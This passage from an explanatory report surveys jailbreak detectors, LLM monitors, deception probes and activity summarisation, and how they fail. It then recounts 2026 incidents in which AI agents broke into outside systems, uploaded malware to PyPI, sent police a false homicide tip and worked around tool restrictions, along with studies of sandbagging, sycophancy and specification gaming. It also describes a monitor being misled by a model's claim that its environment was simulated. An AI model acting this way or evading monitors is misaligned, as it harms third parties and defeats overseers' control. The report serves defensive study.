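r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + m_k)/k,

where m_j is the number of harmful references that are closer than the j-th nearest harmless one. With k = 3, the average rank is 2 if the three closest references are all harmless. If two harmful references are closer than any harmless one, the harmless references rank third, fourth and fifth, and the average is 4. The sequence of these averages from layer to layer describes how the prompt moves between harmless and harmful neighborhoods. An isolation forest learns the sequences of harmless prompts and flags unusual ones.

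Zhang and colleagues expected jailbreaks to start near harmful requests and drift toward harmless prompts as the model processes them. MTK is a one-class detector in that it is trained without jailbreaks, but its features depend on a catalogue of harmful requests. On Llama 2, it caught 95% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 5%. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to bake a bomb-shaped cake.

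The harmless prompts in that test came from Dolly, a curated set of instructions that also supplied some of the references. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly, then applied it to prompts from real chatbot users. MTK flagged between 12% and 27% of the harmless ones, depending on the model. Other detectors had the same problem. On WildChat, a collection of real user prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target. An equally small sample of real prompts gave a more accurate threshold, so the small number of calibration prompts was not the cause.

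Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught far fewer attacks. The next table gives averages over twelve jailbreak families, including AutoDAN, PAIR, DrAttack and Zulu. It also includes a linear probe trained on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts. The probe is an attack-trained detector whose catalogue contains harmful requests but none of the tested jailbreak families.

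| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, FPR on real prompts, threshold from Dolly | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| MTK, FPR on real prompts, threshold from real prompts | 5.4% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| MTK, AUROC | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| MTK, attacks caught at a target FPR of 5% | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |
| Probe, attacks caught at a target FPR of 5% | 70.5% | 68.3% | 50.6% | 40.3% |
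| MTK, attacks caught at a target FPR of 1% | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| Probe, attacks caught at a target FPR of 1% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |

At a target false-positive rate of 5%, MTK caught more attacks than the probe on three of the four models, but at 1% the probe caught more on three of the four. The probe caught an average of 41.6% of attacks on Llama 3 at the 1% target, the highest average of any internal detector at that target. The results at 1% are rough because the evaluation used 500 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate means only five were flagged.

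Anthropic's probe and classifier let through far fewer attacks and refused a much smaller share of harmless prompts than the system Tehabsim and colleagues tested, but the figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic's system detects a narrow set of subjects and was trained on a large set of examples of them, much as Sommer and Paxson recommended for intrusion detection. Cunningham and colleagues also count an attack as successful only if it produces a detailed harmful answer, while Tehabsim and colleagues count every attack prompt, including those that would have failed. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automated judge had rated harmful, only 3 contained harmful information that someone could act on.

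### High AUROC with almost no detection

Some detectors missed nearly all the attacks in a family despite a high AUROC for it. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for the SAA family but caught only 0.2% of its attacks at a target false-positive rate of 5%. This can happen when the attacks in a family have very similar scores. If they all had the same score and 8% of harmless prompts scored higher, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts would miss every attack. Lowering the threshold to flag 9% would catch them all. MTK's results on Llama 2 followed this pattern, with detection of SAA rising from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

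Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had such a gap on at least one sizable family, with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% target. In other cases the AUROC itself was low. HiddenDetect, which compares a prompt's activations with those typical of refusals, had an AUROC of 0.09 for SAA on Llama 3, so it usually scored those attacks as less suspicious than ordinary prompts.

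A much simpler detector, based on *perplexity*, caught every SAA attack on three of the four models at a target of 1%. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and the detector used the highest perplexity in any short stretch of the prompt. It did poorly on attack families written in fluent language and caught only 9% to 17% of attacks on average. An operator could run it alongside an internal detector, although each additional detector adds false alarms.

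### Changing the reference prompts

MTK's coverage depended heavily on which reference prompts were in the bank. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the bank for Mistral and kept everything else fixed, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. The random seed, which determines the bank among other things, also affected the published results. Of the about 50 seeds that Tehabsim and colleagues tried, those in MTK's released code had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. They don't speculate about why, but an operator who drew a new bank should expect somewhat worse results than those published.

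To test whether the references could close a specific gap, they replaced 200 of the 800 harmful references with prompts resembling SAA, none of which appeared in the test. They then reset the threshold on real prompts for a false-positive rate of 5%. As a control, they replaced the same 200 references with ordinary harmful requests. The figures are averages over three versions of the reference bank.

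| Share caught at a target FPR of 5% | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA, original references | 4.0% | 0.2% | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| SAA, with SAA-like references | 70.6% | 100% | 32.4% | 100% |
| Other 11 families, original references | 61.0% | 78.5% | 47.2% | 56.3% |
| Other 11 families, control | 55.5% | 78.9% | 41.7% | 55.9% |
| Other 11 families, with SAA-like references | 56.4% | 72.7% | 9.5% | 49.2% |

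On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new references raised detection of SAA from about 1% or less to 100%, while average detection of the other families fell by 6 to 7 percentage points. On Llama 2, detection of the other families fell about as much in the control, so that drop may be unrelated to SAA. On Mistral, MTK caught less of SAA after the change and almost none of the other attacks.

On the three models where MTK originally missed most SAA prompts, those prompts had fewer harmful references among their neighbors than ordinary harmless prompts did, which is not what Zhang and colleagues' account of jailbreaks would suggest. The isolation forest responds to any unusual sequence, so it can flag a prompt for looking too harmless as well as for looking harmful. Adding SAA-like prompts to the harmful half of the bank gave the attacks harmful neighbors and also changed the sequences of all other prompts.

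Ye and colleagues found a similar trade-off when labeled examples of shirts made a detector worse at spotting boots. In both cases, examples from one family of failures changed the scores of others, and an average over all families could hide the loss. An operator who adds references after each new jailbreak would therefore need to retest every older family at the threshold in use.

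## Monitoring language models for deception and cheating

A language model can misbehave without anyone attacking it. It may agree with a user's mistake, hide a forbidden action from its supervisor, or pass a programming test by tampering with it. Developers have few real examples of such behavior, and future models may misbehave in ways that nobody has thought of. The existing examples are also hard to label, because a false answer can be a lie or an honest error.

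### Language models as monitors

The usual approach is to have one language model check another's work. The monitor reads a task and a response, sometimes with the written reasoning behind it, and decides whether the response contains misbehavior. Unless someone fine-tunes the monitor, its standard for misbehavior comes from its instructions and from pretraining on text about lying and cheating, so it is neither a one-class detector nor one trained on attacks.

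*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) tested 22 models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open. Most were inexpensive models from 2025, because a monitor must read a lot of text. The benchmark has 3,010 cases, half of them misbehavior and half harmless responses to the same tasks. One category of misbehavior is *specification gaming*, meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

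| Category | Cases | Example of misbehavior | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | Writing insecure code | Existing collections of good and bad responses |
| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | Adopting a wrong answer hinted at in the prompt | The same model answers correctly without the hint |
| Specification gaming | 876 | Inventing citations to satisfy a grader | Two experts agree that the model gamed the task |

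The monitors missed from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehavior. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Some of this trade-off only reflects how readily each model answers "yes". A monitor that flagged 70% of all responses at random would miss 30% of the misbehavior and have a false positive rate of 70%. But the models also differed in skill, and a few, such as GLM-4.7 and Grok 4 Fast, did comparatively well on both measures.

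The monitors caught safety violations most easily. When Yang and colleagues asked the monitors to quote evidence for each accusation, the monitors missed fewer violations but raised far more false alarms. They missed sycophancy much more often, and asking for evidence did little to help, perhaps because biased reasoning is spread through a response and no single sentence shows it.

Half of the benchmark's cases are misbehavior, but the share in ordinary use is tiny. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarizes Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. The true share may be higher, because this figure includes only what the monitoring caught. If two completions in a million were dishonest, a monitor with a 3% false positive rate that caught both would also raise about 30,000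 false alarms.

### Fine-tuning on 153,581 examples

Yang and colleagues also built an attack-trained monitor by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They collected 153,581 training examples, mainly of misbehavior that is easy to produce in quantity, excluding all of the benchmark's responses. They trained versions of the monitor on the whole collection and on single categories, and tested each version on the other categories.

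Training a monitor on insecure code reduced the share of insecure code it missed from 59% to zero, at a false positive rate of 3%. But the same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in programming tasks.

Training on sycophantic answers to questions produced a monitor that missed little misbehavior in almost every category, but its false positive rate was between 64% and 93%. Flagging 80% of responses at random would also catch 80% of misbehavior, so the monitor's low miss rate is poor evidence that it learned a general idea of dishonesty.

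Training on the full collection reduced false alarms overall and improved detection of safety violations. However, it raised the share of specification gaming that the monitor missed from 49% to 70%. Yang and colleagues describe this type of failure as unseen in training. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern. Examples of known failures made other failures harder to detect, just as labels for shirts made boots harder to detect.

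Calibration may explain part of the loss. The fine-tuned monitor flagged fewer harmless responses, so its threshold for flagging any response may have risen. The benchmark records only yes-or-no verdicts, which cannot distinguish a higher threshold from a weaker ability to tell gaming from honest work. A score with an adjustable threshold could. If the monitor still scored gaming as more suspicious than honest work, an operator could recover the lost detections by lowering the threshold, but false alarms would also increase.

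### How deception probes work

A monitor that reads only text may have no way to recognize a well-told lie. If the model represents internally that it is deceiving someone, a linear probe on its activations might detect this. The probe takes a list of activations a and computes

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b))),

where training chooses the weights w and the offset b. The difficulty is finding examples from which to learn them.

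In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research compared two sets of examples for training probes to detect deception from a model's activations. One set contained honest and deceptive responses in simple role-playing scenarios. In the other, the model was told to act as either an honest or a dishonest person, and the same factual statement followed both instructions. Because the statement was identical, a probe trained on the activations over it had to rely on what the instruction changed inside the model. To score a new response, the probe averages its scores over the tokens.

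This is an attack-trained detector whose training examples are easy to produce, but it assumes that playing a liar resembles lying. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes relied on a similar contrast between generic statements. The probe may learn to recognize something else that the instruction changes, such as the topic of dishonesty or the act of playing a character. Neither might be present when a model deceives someone on its own initiative.

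### Transfer to other kinds of lying

The Apollo study tested its probes on more realistic deception by Llama 3.3 70B, including concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC for telling deceptive responses from honest ones was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the dataset. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones.

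These are strong results for kinds of deception absent from the training data. But ordinary chat rarely concerns deception, so the 1% target doesn't show how often the probe would flag an honest confession, a lawyer's question about fraud or a chapter of a spy novel. These kinds of benign novelty matter most for a deception detector. The team concluded that the probes were promising but not yet a robust defense.

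*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, in seven datasets that vary the model's reason for lying and what the lie is about. The three lie-detection techniques tested on it, some based on text and some on activations, consistently missed certain kinds of lies. They did worst where the transcript alone does not reveal whether the model lied. This is a serious weakness because probes are most useful in those cases.

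Researchers can also judge a probe by how much it improves a monitor that already reads the text. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim compared monitors with and without access to the probe's score for each token. They describe the improvement as weak but encouraging. A high AUROC on obvious lies can overstate a probe's value, since a text monitor might catch the same lies.

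All these tests need reliable labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. A statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false, and a model that says something false on request may only be following instructions. AutoMonitor-Bench deals with part of this problem by including sycophantic answers only if the same model was right without the hint, and gamed tasks only if both experts agreed. These rules make the labels more trustworthy but favor misbehavior that people can recognize.

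### A new model or a new kind of failure

A probe also has to work on new models, which developers release every few months. A text monitor can read any model's output, but a probe trained on one model's activations does not work on another, because the same activation values represent different things. Retraining the probe means collecting labeled failures again for every release, which is expensive.

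*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that works on new models without further labels. The monitor uses *attention maps*, which record how much weight each attention head gives to every earlier token as the model processes a new one. Heads with similar functions appear in many models, but in different positions. To illustrate this, Bar-Shalom and colleagues computed an attention-based signal of *hallucination* (false or unsupported content) for every head in Llama 2 and Mistral, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Both models showed a clear signal, but the values at matching positions had a correlation of only 0.04.

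The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with the weights that process their outputs, does not change the function the model computes. LEMON is therefore a network whose output does not depend on the order of the heads. It learns which patterns across heads matter. A simple average over all heads in a layer would also ignore their order, but it would discard the differences between them.

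Layers work in sequence, so swapping them changes the result. But models have different numbers of layers, so layer 20 in one need not correspond to layer 20 in another. As an approximation, LEMON treats a shift in layer numbers as if it made no difference. It then represents the text as a graph, with tokens as points and attention as the connections between them, and updates its score as the model writes.

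Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested LEMON on language models for which it had no labeled examples, using 16 models and six datasets in all. LEMON outperformed every baseline at detecting hallucinations and jailbreaks, with an AUROC up to 0.14 higher than the strongest alternative, and added less than 8% overhead to text generation. An operator could use it to stop a response partway through.

LEMON learns from labeled hallucinations to detect hallucinations in a new model, and does the same for jailbreaks. Its results show that some known failures leave similar traces in many models, but not that a monitor trained on hallucinations would detect a model concealing insider trading. The Apollo study tested whether detection transfers to new kinds of deception in the same model. Detecting an unfamiliar kind of deception in a new model requires both kinds of transfer.

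### Grouping and summarizing model activity

If no detector covers unanticipated failures, people can look for them in records of what models do. The records are far too long to read, so developers use language models to condense them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Anthropic's system for this in *Clio*:

1. A language model summarizes features of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
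2. Another model converts the summaries into lists of numbers, and an algorithm groups similar ones.
3. A language model gives each group a title and a description.
4. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which analysts can browse without reading the original conversations.

Clio groups conversations without using a trusted set or a list of attacks, and analysts decide which groups are a problem. In one case it revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search engine spam. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that judged conversations one at a time had nothing to flag. Analysts can also compare the groups with the results of existing classifiers to find topics that the classifiers wrongly flag or miss.

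The method works best on behavior that occurs many times. To protect privacy, Clio drops groups that represent too few people, and a single strange event would probably disappear into a larger group anyway. In tests on artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, but this is little evidence of how well it handles rare events. EleutherAI's quantum entropy method had the same limitation.

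In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues adapted the idea for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A model summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries. This can reveal a harmful pattern across steps that look harmless individually, but each summary may omit an important detail.

A newer method has Claude review its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds a short instruction after each response, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and why. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially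 harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they cannot reveal harms that both miss. Self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. But Anthropic designed self-assessment to find misuse by people, and Clio to show how people use its models in general. A model's own misconduct may be harder to find this way, especially if the model that misjudged an action also assesses it.

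### How Anthropic discovered its models' unintended actions

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its models had acted on real computer systems without permission. Searches conducted after the incidents uncovered most of them.

In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), the disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations, which turned up three incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The evaluations were supposed to be offline, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

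The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six. Anthropic instead used an automated search, which missed some runs that had internet access. Anthropic found those runs, and a fourth incident in them, in August while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

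Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million records (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is a useful check, although Anthropic had chosen the filter after learning what the known incidents looked like.

This filter looks for a condition that certain failures require, so it is broader than a signature. A model cannot attack an outside system without reaching it, however it carries out the attack. The filter also needs no model of normal behavior. But it would miss a failure entirely inside the test environment, such as falsifying the results of an experiment.

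Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed on October 9. It describes four categories of less severe behavior:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using services that shorten web addresses to get around limits on a tool for fetching pages

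Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that Anthropic found these cases in a review of model activity begun in July. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the Philadelphia police's form to send an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the tip's notification e-mail went to spam, and that nobody at Anthropic or the police knew of the tip until the company found it in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later.

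In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 evaluation runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Case | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Three break-ins during cybersecurity tests | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
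| A fourth break-in, in January 2026 | Collecting records for METR in August |
| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests | A report by AISI |
| The false police tip | A search of test logs, 72 days later |

None of these discoveries came from an alarm that stopped the action, and Anthropic acknowledges that its testing before release had not led it to expect misbehavior this severe. But the cases do not show that live detectors cannot work, because the models in the four break-ins ran without the safeguards against hacking that accompany released models, as is standard in cybersecurity tests.

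Anthropic later tested several monitors on the three original break-ins. Claude Fable 5's classifiers for hacking would have blocked all three, but the assigned task in those tests was to hack something, so the classifiers might also have blocked the legitimate exercise. The company's monitors for dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two of the three. Another set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted its reasoning that the internet was simulated.

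Anthropic's analyses of Mythos 5's activations did little to establish whether it believed this, though they weakly suggested that its statements sometimes did not match its internal state. Editing the record and rerunning the model gave more convincing evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the edited record showed unambiguously that the environment was real.

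Developers can add a failure to the catalogue once someone has found it. In a separate set of case studies, Anthropic argues that examples such as an agent that alters records or hides a code change let developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. After the break-ins, the company added tests of this kind to its pre-release checks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that new tools blocked all the cases in the October report when Anthropic tried them. As with the classifier that Anthropic built for one jailbreak, a defense's success on the cases that inspired it doesn't show how well it would handle new ones.

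### What counts as normal for an agent

A one-class detector, which might help catch failures that nobody anticipated, needs a definition of normal behavior. If normal means whatever an agent usually does, some of this misbehavior counts as normal. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 21% of AISI's runs. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A detector trained on unreviewed records of these tests would treat such actions as normal.

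Developers could fit the detector only to records that someone has checked. But those records reflect the tasks and abilities of the agents that produced them. A more capable model may solve a problem in a way its predecessor never found, and a detector fitted to the predecessor may flag the improvement. Refitting the detector to the new model removes these false alarms, but it also removes alarms about any bad habits that came with the new abilities.

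Comparing runs of the same task would partly avoid this problem. If 34 runs of a test stay within its limits and nine don't, the nine may stand out whatever the task is. The baseline also changes along with the agent. However, this method requires many runs of each task, and when 80% of them are harmful, the well-behaved runs are the anomalies. Comparing the agent's reasons instead of its actions can also miss misbehavior, since a scheming model may betray its overseers for the same reason it has always acted on.

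Competence and misconduct can also look alike. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's description of most of the October cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Users want a coding agent to persist when a tool fails. In one of these cases, a model could not reach a university's online tool, so it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. On the user's own server, finding that flaw could have been useful debugging. The actions might look almost the same to a detector that had no data on who owned the server.

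Normal behavior could instead be defined as permitted behavior. In a test that is supposed to be offline, any internet connection is abnormal, regardless of how capable the agent is or how it connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that uses this kind of knowledge about what is permitted. It checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the action and alerts a person. Normal behavior is easier to define in this narrow setting, as it was for Unix programs with a limited range of system calls.

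Permissions work only if someone states them. None of the prompts in the four break-ins specified which systems the model could attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

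The false police tip shows how a list of rules can leave a gap. Claude's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Filling in a form was an ordinary action for such an agent. A monitor could have recognized the problem only by understanding that this form asked for evidence about a killing and that Claude had none.
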